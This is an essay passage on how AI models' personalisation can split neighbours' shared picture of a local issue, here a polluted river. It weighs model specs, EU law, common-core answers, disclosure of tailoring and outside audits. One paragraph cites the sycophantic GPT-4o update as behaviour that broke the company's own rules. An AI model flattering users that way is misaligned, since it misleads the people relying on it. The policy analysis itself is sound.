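In the river town, the law might forbid assistants from helping anyone threaten a neighbour. A company might require its assistant to give the official test results in any answer about drinking water. Within those limits, the factory worker could still ask for short, gentle answers that take his job into account.

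The framework determines whose rule takes priority, but not what the rules should be. It is meant to restrain unsafe and undesirable outputs, and the answers about the river are neither. All four would pass all three tiers, because checking one answer at a time can't reveal that four acceptable answers have sent four households in different directions. To prevent this, a limit would have to apply across answers, for example by requiring every answer about the river to mention the council hearing.

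### The same facts in different styles

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a model may pick up a user's preferred tone from context, but truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that "can only be overridden by explicit instructions". If an assistant remembers that the factory worker doubts the measurements, it may answer him more gently, but it shouldn't report different results. He can still ask for the best case for the factory. OpenAI argues that requiring an explicit request keeps the change visible, which is true for him, but the retired teacher has no way of knowing what he asked for.

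OpenAI introduced a rewritten Model Spec in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found that the company's "red line" commitments hadn't changed. One of these, as OpenAI (2025) worded it, is that personalisation in products such as ChatGPT should never override any principle above the Spec's lowest level, which contains most rules about style.

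These rules limit changes to facts more than changes to emphasis. The 2025 version barred models from steering users through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", but only when the model was pursuing an agenda of its own. An assistant that opens with water filters because the mother likes practical advice has no such agenda, so it arguably follows the rule. The same version allowed businesses that build on OpenAI's models to give them a political viewpoint, even though users might not realise it, but was stricter about ChatGPT itself.

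Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also divides control into layers. Anthropic sets the outer limits, businesses can adjust Claude within them, and users can adjust it further within what those businesses allow. By default, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions and not to volunteer opinions on them, but Claude shouldn't use balance as an excuse to avoid uncomfortable facts. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage people to think for themselves instead of relying on Claude.

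Keeping facts the same for every user is clearly feasible, since most models in the audits already did so on settled science. Because they already do this, the measure wouldn't change much, and it wouldn't affect framing or priorities.

### A common answer first

A developer could go further and give everyone the same first answer, then tailor it only for users who ask, as Cen, of the MIT election study, suggested. In the river town, the common answer might give the test results, what nobody knows yet, the main options and the date of the hearing. The mother could then ask about filters.

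Many users might not mind getting a common answer by default, since Americans of both parties rated neutral answers highest in Hall's survey. But someone who has to ask for tailoring every day may tire of it, particularly if the common answer is too long or technical for her. The assistant could still adapt its style, as long as the content stayed the same.

The common answer would work as a public signal only if residents knew that everyone who asked about the river got the same information. A line at the top of the answer could tell them this, but they would have to believe it. If neighbours used different assistants, the companies that make them would also have to agree on the content.

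Deciding which questions should get the common answer is harder. The mother may only ask which filter to buy, and the couple may only ask when to sell their house. Both will miss the common answer if it appears only when someone asks what is wrong with the river. But if it appears whenever the river might be relevant, the couple will get a notice about a council hearing when they wanted help choosing an estate agent.

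The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests or behaviour. The duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them.

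It is less clear how far the law applies to chatbots. In 2025, OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, far above the threshold, and the Commission began assessing whether to designate it. Designation alone wouldn't settle whether the duty applies to everything the assistant writes, because the duty covers systems that suggest or rank information. A list of search results easily fits that description, but advice shaped by the assistant's memory of earlier conversations fits it less well.

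Even if the duty fully covered chatbots, it would give users a choice without ensuring that they all get the same answer. ChatGPT users can already turn memory off. A resident who does so gets an answer that isn't personalised, but she still doesn't know what her neighbours read, and most of them may have left memory on.

### Showing people what the tuning changed

Users could keep their tailored answers and also see how the tailoring changed them. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec takes a step in this direction. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), it says users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. It also says models should give full and accurate answers when asked how they used context, and should keep what a user said separate from what the model inferred.

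But the user has to ask. Mowshowitz summarises the new guidance as telling the model to use context silently or naturally where possible. This makes conversation pleasant, but the mother has no reason to ask about a hearing that her assistant left out.

An assistant could tell her, without being asked, how her profile changed an answer. It would write one answer with the profile and one without, compare them, and add a line such as "Without your profile, this answer would have started with Thursday's hearing." This would roughly double the computing needed. The line could also mislead her, because chatbots' answers vary from one try to the next and the hearing might have dropped out by chance. The assistant would need to compare several answers of each kind to tell whether the profile was the reason.

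Such a notice might help. Egorov and Sonin's model and the eight-week persuasion experiment both suggest that people who notice a slant can correct for it or stop using the assistant. But missing facts are harder to correct for than a visible slant.

Showing her how her answer compares with what other people read would do more to help residents coordinate. Her assistant might add that 240 people nearby asked about the river this week and that 150 of them read about the hearing. If everyone saw the same figures, they would work somewhat like the number of likes on a local post. But a company can count only its own users, and the factory could inflate the figures with fake accounts. If only three residents had asked, their neighbours might also guess who they were, so the company would have to hide the count until enough people had asked.

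### Pointing to common sources and to other people

If all four assistants linked to the same council notice, all four households could read the same words and forward them. Marchal and colleagues call for technical provenance systems, which would help people trace where an assistant's information came from. But links only help people who open them, and fewer than half of those who use chatbots for news say they regularly click through.

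Assistants could also point people to each other, as VK groups did for Russian protesters. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a section added to the Spec in October 2025, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages models from contributing to users' isolation. Its examples are about friendship, romance and loneliness. In one, a user thinks about giving up on all their friends, and the model suggests talking to those friends. The same reasoning could apply to a residents' group, though that is a different kind of tie.

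The 2026 version gives a better basis for this measure. Mowshowitz reports that a model should check with the user about a new opportunity she might want. That seems to justify an assistant telling the mother once that 30 neighbours are asking the factory to treat its waste, but it doesn't justify continuing to press her. The Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". It also promotes human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". Joining a group can be part of that, but the description is about individuals.

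If the mother has written in her settings that she wants no politics, her assistant should say nothing about the group. Leaving users in control therefore means that the measure will miss some of the people it is meant to reach. I would make an exception for a warning that the water is unsafe.

Someone also has to decide which groups an assistant should list. The factory could set up its own "Friends of the River" with a better website than the residents have. An assistant that lists every group would include the factory's, but it would be taking a side if it left that group out.

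### Checking from outside

Publishing rules doesn't guarantee that models follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) finds significant gaps between rules and behavior and gives the flattering GPT-4o update as an example, since OpenAI's own rules discouraged sycophancy at the time. OpenAI says that training can lag behind its Model Spec or accidentally teach a model to break it. The company has released tests of how well its models comply, but it also says that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which includes memory and custom instructions. Those features cause many of the differences between users, so an audit has to test complete accounts.

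Suppose auditors create two accounts, one with the mother's history and one with the teacher's, and ask each about the river 200 times. The hearing comes up in 45% of the mother's answers and 60% of the teacher's. Chance would typically move the gap by about 5 percentage points, so a 15-point gap is good evidence of tailoring. With only 20 answers each, chance would typically move it by about 16 points, and the same gap would be very weak evidence.

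Audits also have to be regular, because companies keep changing their models, as Grok's shifting answers on abortion showed. The MIT researchers put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign. According to Kulp's *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (2025), Chara Podimata, one of the researchers, thinks such studies should be done at every American election. That would help with national politics but would miss local issues, such as those about a river.

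Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* argues that publishing a company's rules lets people see which behaviours are "intended versus unintended". Auditors can then compare their results with those rules. Published audits could also help residents directly. If they showed that assistants nearly always gave everyone the same facts about water safety, the teacher could reasonably assume that the factory worker had read what she had. If they showed large differences, she would know to ask him what he had read.

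### Who would write the common part?

The main objection to these measures is that a mandatory common core would give whoever wrote it the power that newspaper editors and broadcasters used to have. A few companies would hold that power over more than a billion people, or governments would take it from them. If the law required every answer about the river to repeat the council's account, and the council left out the problem to protect the factory's jobs, all the assistants in town would help to hide it.

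A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose 100 residents ask about the river, each answer has a 70% chance of naming the real source of the pollution, and everyone who reads the truth speaks at the hearing. If the answers are independent, about 70 people will learn the truth. With one common answer, either all 100 will or nobody will. The table shows the chance that enough people speak:

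| | Town needs 60 speakers | Town needs 80 speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | About 99% | About 2% |
| One common answer | 70% | 70% |

The common answer is much better when the town needs nearly everyone, and worse when it doesn't. Assistants already share many of their mistakes, so separate answers offer less protection than the calculation suggests. The calculation also assumes that whoever writes the common answer is honest. Someone who wanted to protect the factory could write an answer that makes the chance zero in both cases.

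One reply is that a small number of people already shape what everyone reads. Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". They cite one project in which five contractors supplied half of the human feedback used to train a model, and another in which about 20 workers supplied 80%. So leaving out a deliberate common core wouldn't make assistants neutral. But that doesn't mean companies or states should have more of this power.

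Another reply is to let the public write the core. For Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a chatbot and could propose their own. OpenAI says that "the defaults of a model are powerful", and it later collected views from over 1,000 people worldwide and used them to revise its Spec. But these were consultations, and OpenAI reviewed the results internally before changing anything. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic doesn't say who has to approve changes to Claude's constitution, though he thinks it is too early to make it hard to amend. OpenAI published at least five versions of its Spec between September 2025 and October 2026, so a promise in one version may not last long.

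A thousand strangers also can't know what matters in one town. A panel of residents drawn by lot could decide what a common answer about the river should include, and both the factory worker and the teacher could be chosen for it.

The core could also be limited to the test results, the main disputes about them, the public meetings and links to the original documents, without ranking the options or recommending one. That leaves less room for abuse, although someone still decides which tests and disputes to list.

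Finally, the core could be a default that users can switch off. This answers much of the objection, because a resident who distrusts the council can get her information another way. It also needn't prevent coordination, since joint action rarely needs everyone. If the hearing needs 60 speakers and 80 of the 100 residents keep the default, enough people will still have read the same thing. But the people most likely to switch it off may be those who already distrust their neighbours.
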